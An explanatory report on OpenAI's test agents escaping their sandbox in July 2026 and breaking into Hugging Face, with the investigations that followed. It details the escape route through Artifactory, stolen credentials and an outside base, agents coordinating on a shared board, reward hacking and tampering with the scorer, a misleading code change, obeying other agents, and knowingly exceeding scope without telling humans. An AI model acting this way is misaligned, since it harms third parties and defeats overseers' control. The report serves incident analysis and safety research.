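# AI developers' agents breaking into other AI companies' systems

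## Agents, test environments and intrusions between AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking a hacking test and broke in to look for the answers. Redwood Research, a research organisation, and METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the case together. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, put the number of agents that joined the attack at 700.

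An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. This one happened during a safety exercise, and software picked the target. One AI company was running the software, and another owned the system it accessed.

### Agents and hacking tests

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and leaves it to work through many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the output goes back to the model, and the model writes the next command. OpenAI's research environment could supply a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. A task can take hundreds of these rounds. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of hacking problems, and the average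 attempt took 375 calls to the model and about 70 minutes.

An agent that can find and fix a fault in a program has much of the skill needed to exploit one. So before releasing a model, developers run cyber evaluations, which test how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in software or networks. In a common kind, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and a practice network, and must break into a machine on that network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company first ran such tests in February 2025, with a set of 40 challenges.

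ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, is much harder. Each of its 898 tasks is built on a known weakness in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the weakness and has to develop it into a working attack. To pass, it must retrieve the flag and also use the weakness it was given. A second AI system checks this from the record of the attempt, because agents often find an easier way in. Getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. With two hours per task and the usual protections on the target software turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections back on and re-ran the solved tasks, the counts fell to 45 and 21. These results are from May 2026, and the agents that attacked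 Hugging Face ran on newer models.

Developers use these numbers to decide which safeguards a model needs before the public gets it.

### Why the safeguards come off, and what the sandbox is for

A released model is normally protected against misuse by training that makes it refuse some requests and by separate filters that monitor traffic and block anything resembling an attack. Both interfere with measuring what the model can do. When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an attack. A score of zero obtained this way reflects the filters, and doesn't help in judging what would happen if a user got round them, or if a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran it without filters.

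"Safeguards off" can mean different things, though. The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests ran without filters or monitoring but kept their safety training; Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. OpenAI's July agents ran without the filters and with "reduced cyber refusals", according to the company's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). Wang and colleagues removed only the filters, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds.

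Anthropic says testing like this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The containment comes from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a running agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's commands and restrict what those commands can affect outside the sandbox.

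A test environment completely cut off from the internet would be easier to guard but less useful, since ordinary programming involves downloading other people's software. As a compromise, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog, on its own machines. Artifactory could download software packages from the internet, and the agents could download them from Artifactory.

The agents found a zero-day (a weakness the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in Artifactory and used it to get online. They then collected publicly exposed credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) and used them, along with further weaknesses, to get into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve real users.

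Containment also fails in more mundane ways. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, a test environment run by an outside company had a working internet connection that neither company knew about, although the model had been told it had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. ComplexDiscovery rightly warns against lumping such cases together, since an agent that misbehaves within the environment its testers gave it has not escaped.

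### Accidents, espionage, permission and broken terms

News coverage tends to use "hack" for four different things. Blame and remedy depend on which one took place.

An *unintended intrusion* is one that a developer's agent commits and that nobody at the developer ordered or wanted. The Hugging Face case fits this definition. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, spent a day working through the case with OpenAI and concluded that there was "no malicious intent on their part". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted in *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026), objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the agents were following a prompt that asked for complex attacks. Cools has a point about the safeguards, but the prompt set the agents to work on practice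 targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them. "Unintended" describes only the break-in, and the people who set up the test may still have been careless.

A *deliberate intrusion* is one that people at a developer order or knowingly allow. An intrusion therefore becomes deliberate if staff notice their agent inside another company's systems and leave it running. The best-known deliberate attack with an agent came from outside the industry. In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies. The Blaze, summarising Anthropic's report, said the hackers persuaded the model to help by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive work. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, independent researchers doubted that the attack was as automated as Anthropic claimed, but nobody suggested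 that it was accidental.

*Authorised security testing* can look identical to an intrusion on a network log, but the owner of the target has agreed to it, either by hiring testers or through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find weaknesses and report them under published rules. Xbow, a security company that appears in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), sends agents into its clients' systems with their permission. Such permission has a scope, which is a list of what the tester may touch. A cyber evaluation stops being authorised testing when the agent leaves the practice network and reaches a machine that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's prompts in the three July cases did not limit where the model could look for the flag, and the company thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

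The last category is a *breach of terms of service* without a break-in. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5 (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). OpenAI replied that it was doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work, and Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for that purpose (The American Bazaar). Most disputes over distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, are also closer to this category than to break-ins. One example is the accusation that US agencies made against six Chinese companies in September 2026 (Defense One 2026, *China is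 trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

The victim usually cannot tell at first whether an intrusion was an accident. Hugging Face could see that an automated system had taken many thousands of actions on its machines, but said in its first public notice that it did not yet know which model was behind them (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI, whose agent it was, supplied the answer on 20 July. Establishing who was behind an intrusion is called attribution, and in this case it depended on OpenAI getting in touch.

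### Why AI companies are exposed to one another

OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold models, datasets and solutions connected with ExploitGym. This was a sensible inference, since much of the industry keeps such material there. Earlier, one agent had come across a related test, CyberGym, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on Modal's machines. The agent took control of that application and searched it for answers. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that Modal's platform was never compromised and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

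Developers also share tests. Researchers at four academic institutions created ExploitGym with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, who commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments. This is a good way to build a benchmark, but it also means that any developer's agents that get stuck on a task have the same reason as OpenAI's to look for the solution, and mostly the same places to look.

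AI developers can also be attacked through their software suppliers. Many companies run Artifactory, so a weakness in it affects all of them. People already attack AI developers by this route. VentureBeat collected four incidents from 2026, involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which the problem was in the software and processes around the models. In one, attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and took credential material from internal code repositories.

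The developers also share third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that one evaluator, the start-up Irregular, ran the environments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reached the internet and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI's incident with Irregular is separate from the Hugging Face one. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) called this a single point of failure, which seems fair because one firm's faulty set-up produced incidents at three competitors. Evaluators can also be targets. In May 2026 METR listed 44 incidents in which agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepped their instructions. In one of them, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR's own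 infrastructure. An evaluator with early access to several developers' unreleased models would be a valuable target for an agent or a person.

Finally, AI companies buy from one another. OpenAI's engineers used Claude until Anthropic stopped them. Computer Weekly reported that Hugging Face defended itself in July partly with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and that Delangue publicly thanked Z.ai. Two months later Z.ai was on the US agencies' list of six. After the attack, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved security teams models with fewer restrictions. Because of ties like these, a rival's agents may already have legitimate accounts on a company's systems, and traffic from a competitor is not suspicious in itself.

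### Gaps in the public record

The best-documented intrusion by one AI company into another involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, and it was not deliberate. Hugging Face is an AI company that hosts other people's models, not a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that it does not compete with OpenAI.

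Six news and web searches found no public account of a frontier developer deliberately sending agents into another developer's systems. The newest results dated from mid-September 2026, so anything revealed later would not have appeared.

That absence is weak evidence, because a competent spy tries not to be noticed and even clumsy accidental intrusions have gone unnoticed for months. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached after its July review had not detected anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, during a search of roughly 481 million transcripts described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Few companies could search on that scale, and a developer that had ordered an intrusion would not want to publish the result.

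The known internal details of these cases come mostly from the developers whose agents were responsible. METR and Redwood Research provide the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but their investigation was brief, and its headline figures cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Anthropic's July account does not name the three affected organisations. One was a security company, and it is unclear whether either of the others builds AI.

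## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in followed about two months of smaller incidents inside OpenAI. Hugging Face published a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report in August. For METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings from the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Only OpenAI covers the weeks before July in any detail, so the account of that period depends on the company's reading of its own logs. Times are in UTC.

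### Notes between agents in May and June

OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 7 May, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The next day, in a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task pointed to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked Artifactory, the internal software store, because it was one of the few tools the agent could reach. The attack failed, but the agent left a file in the store.

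Agents could write to Artifactory as well as download from it, and the first file that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from 20 April. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

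Two months before the break-in, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same protein file, and this one could get online. It guessed that the task came from Hugging Face, searched the site, and tried to fetch the file with an access token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public.

By 26 May, agents had found an unauthorised way onto the internet through Artifactory, partly by using tips from the notes. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this happening. That same day, agents in unrelated research found six more exposed Hugging Face tokens, created a repository with them and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. A looser connection is that the model that did most of the damage in July was in training while the notes and the internet route were available.

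Artifactory was the first system the agents fully took over. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown weakness to make themselves its administrators, and by 29 June they were running their own code on it. They swapped commands, results and credentials through the notes, which they were now using as a message board. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they let it continue. The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July, and the engineers who came to repair it found the administrator-level compromise.

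OpenAI took the store offline and built a new one, which erased the old messages. It also blocked the route the agents had used and told JFrog, the software's maker, about the weakness. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

### A new message board and a base outside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the new tests used tens of thousands of agents or more, some with budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

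At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public web page, again through Artifactory but using a different weakness from the one OpenAI had just blocked. By the afternoon, agents were leaving each other notes there too. The main board grew out of a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

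Artifactory gave the agents only limited access to the internet. On the morning of 9 July, agents took control of the CyberGym application, which a Modal customer had left open to the internet. On it they could run any program and access the internet freely, and they used it as their base for the rest of the campaign. It also became the best source of evidence about them, because Hugging Face's staff later retrieved some of the agents' logs from it.

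The agents had aimed to get material from Hugging Face since 8 July, for reasons related to how they thought OpenAI would score their tests. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. For the rest of that day, the agents' attempts were fairly mild. They tried to open accounts and asked the owners of restricted datasets for access. A few of those requests succeeded, but Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

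### Inside Hugging Face

The break-in itself began early on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38, the agent that had found the logins used a weakness in Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets to get a production server to return internal data, including credentials. The credentials were on the message board by 05:04.

Agents that had been working on other ways to cheat switched to attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and that about 700 joined in total. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. A few agents began coordinating the others and assigned them to separate parts of the attack.

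Hugging Face runs its servers in clusters, groups of machines under one control system. During the evening an agent got full control of one of these machines. Shortly before midnight another agent read a credential for the tool that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. By early on 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to one cluster and had shown that they could create privileged workloads in others. OpenAI says they reached this point less than 13 hours after the first command.

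Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, including those on the outside base and those on its own systems. Of these, 7,677 (44%) took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of the actions failed. These failures did not matter much because so many agents were making attempts.

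At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators don't know why, but they guess that some outside process killed the runs, since nothing on the board suggested that so many agents expected to run out of budget together.

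Many of the agents were no longer taking part in the attack, but those that remained still had access. During 12 July, they and other agents still running in OpenAI's tests collected credentials for databases, the staff messaging platform, code repositories and dozens of outside services. They downloaded a 731 MB file of private CyberGym material from a user's account. Late that evening they used a stolen key to connect their outside base to Hugging Face's internal network, and by 00:50 on 13 July they were downloading source code.

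They also changed the code in one private repository and submitted the change as a draft for review, with a description that falsely made it seem harmless. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached Hugging Face's live service.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The last action it recovered is from 14:14. Some agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one of them posted this to the board.

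The figure of 700 attackers, which has drawn a lot of attention, probably overstates how many an attack like this needs. Agents took both the source code and the 731 MB file from Hugging Face after the mass exit. But they used access that the larger group had gained, so the figure is still relevant.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, had full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they also took private test data and stored some of it, including a 16 MB CyberGym archive they had encrypted, in public Hugging Face repositories.

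Hugging Face found that the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all with names and files that suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It also found that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or software packages were affected. Hugging Face had already said in its first notice that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

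These are the companies' own findings, and outsiders have questioned some details. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes traces of a further group of Hugging Face accounts that it attributes to the agents, and of agents writing to datasets that belong to an official Hugging Face account. The writing to official datasets need not contradict Hugging Face's findings, if the agents used those datasets to pass messages and didn't alter the data that people rely on. The further accounts are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any agent succeed in creating an account. They may have belonged to real users whose credentials had leaked, or OpenAI may have missed some that agents created.

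The agents did less harm than their access would have allowed, partly because of what they were after. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud system a destructive command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. A saboteur would have had no reason to be so careful.

### The two models

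Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. OpenAI's first statement described "a combination" of models that included these two, and its president, Greg Brockman, repeated the phrase to Forlini without ruling out others. The August report identifies only the two. Wijk and colleagues found nothing to contradict this but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

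The research model is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Its agents gained the initial access to Hugging Face and nearly all of the wider access, including to the cloud systems, the code repositories and the messaging platform.

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents got less far. One ran code on a production server and tried to reach the rest of the cluster, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked it. Two others read small amounts of private data, ten rows in one case. At least some of this relied on other agents' work, since one agent repeated an attack that another had already worked out and one used a credential from the message board. This therefore doesn't show that the publicly available model could have done it all by itself. Still, the model took part in the break-in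 when OpenAI ran it without the filters that customers get.

### Other services, and OpenAI's own systems

The agents also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, according to the update OpenAI added to its statement on 28 July. The agents had found the credentials exposed on the internet. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI also mentions "a few" more accounts that agents accessed during other tests.

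The relay appears to be the Modal customer's application. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in the storage account, which was at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no sign that the agents got further into that company's systems. The agents also used free public web tools, such as text-sharing sites, without breaking into them.

Other agents targeted OpenAI. Starting on 9 July, some planted an altered copy of a practice target in Artifactory so that the test would load it and become easy to pass. OpenAI confirmed that the altered copy was in place but found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July, agents gained administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory by exploiting another previously unknown weakness.

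The most serious episode came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Agents running on a third model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but had different late-stage training. That day, agents broke out of their container onto the host machine and gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also created network connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. During the cleanup, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards.

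OpenAI treats the agents' activity on its own systems separately because, it says, that activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The activity did set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face compromise. That seems right for other companies' systems but is more doubtful for OpenAI's own, where the agents gained administrator control of a cluster and access to nearly a thousand secrets.

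### Where the accounts differ

All the accounts agree on the main sequence. They disagree on several details, and most of the differences have an ordinary explanation.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 9 July, 02:28 | 8 July | 7 July, when the test runs began |
| First entry on the main message board | – | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
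| Full control of the Modal customer's application | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 | 9 July, morning |
| Hugging Face logins found on 10 July | – | 14 | 2 |
| Clusters with administrator-level access | several | one, plus privileged access to another | – |

The starting dates differ because each party counts from a different event. Hugging Face could count only from the earliest action in the logs it had recovered from the agents' outside base. In its first notice, it described an intrusion "over a weekend", which fits the time the agents spent on its systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected this in its later, longer account to four and a half days for the whole campaign, with about two and a half inside its systems.

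The accounts of when the message board began differ by seven hours, probably because they define its start differently. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that discovered it could create entries in Artifactory, spent seven hours on other things, and then wrote an entry meant for others to read. OpenAI seems to have dated the board from the discovery.

The two companies' accounts also differ on when an agent first took over the Modal customer's application, and in this case Hugging Face's earlier time looks more plausible. OpenAI's own timeline shows an agent posting full instructions for the takeover at 03:32, which would be odd if no agent succeeded until hours later. OpenAI may be giving the time of the first takeover it could confirm.

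OpenAI's count of 14 logins is probably more reliable. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents reasoned and worked together, and left much of the technical detail to the two companies.

Hugging Face and OpenAI don't really disagree about how far the agents got, and their accounts of the clusters differ mostly in labels. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarising Hugging Face's reconstruction, says the agents became administrators of several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's opening summary lists administrator access to one cluster and a privileged foothold in a second, but later describes "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

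Hugging Face also writes about "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues count 700 agents. This is understandable, since the agents worked through a shared outside base and Hugging Face could not see the message board. The 17,600 actions cannot be compared with the 70,000 messages and files, because Hugging Face counted what the attackers did on the systems whose logs it had, while agents sent the messages to each other inside OpenAI.

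These three accounts agree, but they are not independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and supplied the data for the METR and Redwood study, which did not set out to check OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading. They say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small experiments.

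The best independent evidence is Hugging Face's first notice, published on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It described an autonomous system of agents, more than 17,000 recorded events, stolen credentials and movement through several internal clusters. OpenAI's logs later matched that description, including two stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

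## Why the agents attacked without being told to

OpenAI gave each agent one practice program to break into and one weakness to use. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made it clear that any other approach would count as a failure. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve, and OpenAI's training had rewarded persistence and, by mistake, shortcuts. The agents that kept going found one another on the message board and joined a shared effort to make a cheat pass for an honest solution. They attacked Hugging Face's servers because they thought the company might have something that would help.

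The evidence for this chain is mostly counts, timing and the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model writes to itself as it works through a problem. When investigators report what an agent wanted or believed, they are reporting what it wrote there.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Some faults in a program can't be used to break in, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the weakness supplied. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its results and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

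OpenAI's 22% is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the agent had the right flag. An impossible task would have counted as solved if the agent got the flag some other way.

The 93% may partly reflect how long the agents ran. An agent stops once it has solved its task and submitted the flag, but one with an impossible task can go on until its budget runs out, which in July could take days. That gives it far longer to stumble on a message board, and if it doesn't stop, it will run out of permitted things to try. Time may also partly explain OpenAI's other finding, that agents were more likely to use the board the more reasoning effort they put in. OpenAI says the incident was driven mainly by agents using an "incredibly large amount" of reasoning effort. More reasoning might make an agent more willing to break rules, or it might just give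 it more chances to.

A hacking test also prompts a stuck agent to look for help elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents working on weaknesses in existing software often think of downloading another version of it or looking for instructions online. In OpenAI's sandbox, this led them to Artifactory, the internal software store, where they could see traces of other agents.

An agent with a broken task could have reported the problem and stopped instead of attacking. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and it is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

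### What training had rewarded

OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the software checks only the result, a shortcut scores as high as honest work.

OpenAI found examples of this when it searched its training records. In one, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original, and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there. Both agents got a positive reward, so training reinforced what they had done. The second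 example looks a lot like what happened in July, on a smaller scale, because the permitted tools couldn't do the job and the agent went looking for others.

OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training, in which agents have an official tool for working together and score better when they use it.

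This is good evidence that the agents had these habits before the July test. It is weaker evidence about how much the habits mattered, because OpenAI published trends from a single run and used monitors that it had tuned with hindsight to spot this sort of behavior. OpenAI says that reinforcing the cheating "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July. It is more confident about communication, saying in its technical report that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels and that this "likely" made it easier for the agents to think of using Artifactory as a message board. Willison similarly came to suspect, from OpenAI's conference talk, that the trouble first arose while OpenAI was training a new model and that this was key to what went wrong.

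About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent. That training may have made the agents more likely to attack, but the share also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have published those numbers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considered fit for the public, also took part.

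### From a cheat to a shared project

Within about four hours of the main board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. This let them cheat on any task by producing the right flag without breaking into anything.

However, the agents had learned from the ExploitGym paper about the second check, on whether an agent used the intended weakness, and they concluded that the scorer would fail any agent that had got the flag another way. They even described agents that had only seen such a flag as "poisoned". OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag and passed. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame", in which the agents reasoned at length about how to pass a check that the test didn't have. Some of them were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

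The board's main project was therefore to find a general way of making a cheat look legitimate. The agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

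Agents helped one another even when it did nothing for their own task, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, though many of these had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified, so they had less to lose. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, and other agents urged it on. It wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was "rational."

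Agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI describes one that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because the user had not asked for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to the outside investigators that training agents to collaborate might explain why they treated such posts as instructions, but the investigators were not allowed to look into it.

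The best measure of the board's influence comes from 11 July, when an agent found a way to extract internal data from a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents had been busy with other projects and switched within hours of the news, so the board clearly had an effect. The size of that effect is harder to determine because agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat, and there is no comparison group of similar agents that got the same opportunity without hundreds of others already taking it.

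### What they wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, was that the agents had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it.

The analysis covers the 100 agents that joined between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and tagged every reason each agent gave, so one agent could have several.

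| What the agent was after | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Anything useful that might turn up | 44 |
| Completing an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A reset of its practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. The search for Hugging Face logins had begun with such records. On 9 July the agent that started the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging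 Face that contained another model's attempts at the related CyberGym test, and asked whether anyone could get in.

The exact percentages therefore don't deserve much weight. The hour also isn't typical of the whole attack, because many agents joined later, when there was more to break into. But the order of events supports the investigators. The agents had every flag two days before they broke into Hugging Face, and many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an ordinary answer key would have been of little use to them.

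Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra admitted being surprised by how much thought the agents gave to the scorer.

If the agents had wanted only answers, developers could largely solve the problem by keeping answers off the internet. But agents that want to know how a scorer works have reason to break into almost anything connected with the test. Many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran its own command there had written that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration", even if all their attempts had failed.

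### Agents that knew it was out of scope

The agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. It found many such signs, and no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside its scope but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

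That short remark describes most of the causal chain. But it is only one agent's reasoning, and the sample was small, so the share of the 700 attackers that reasoned the same way is unknown. What a model writes before acting may also not be what causes it to act.

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Others were inconsistent about what they would refuse. One agent had found an email account on a system the agents had hacked, and it asked the board whether it could use the account to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the stolen logins and, a day later, the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

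None of the agents told a human. A search of all 1,300 or so transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about reporting what was going on. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. But Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. Nearly all of the agents' attempts at deception targeted the automated scorer and security checks. The researchers add that GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable.

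### A failure of containment or of alignment

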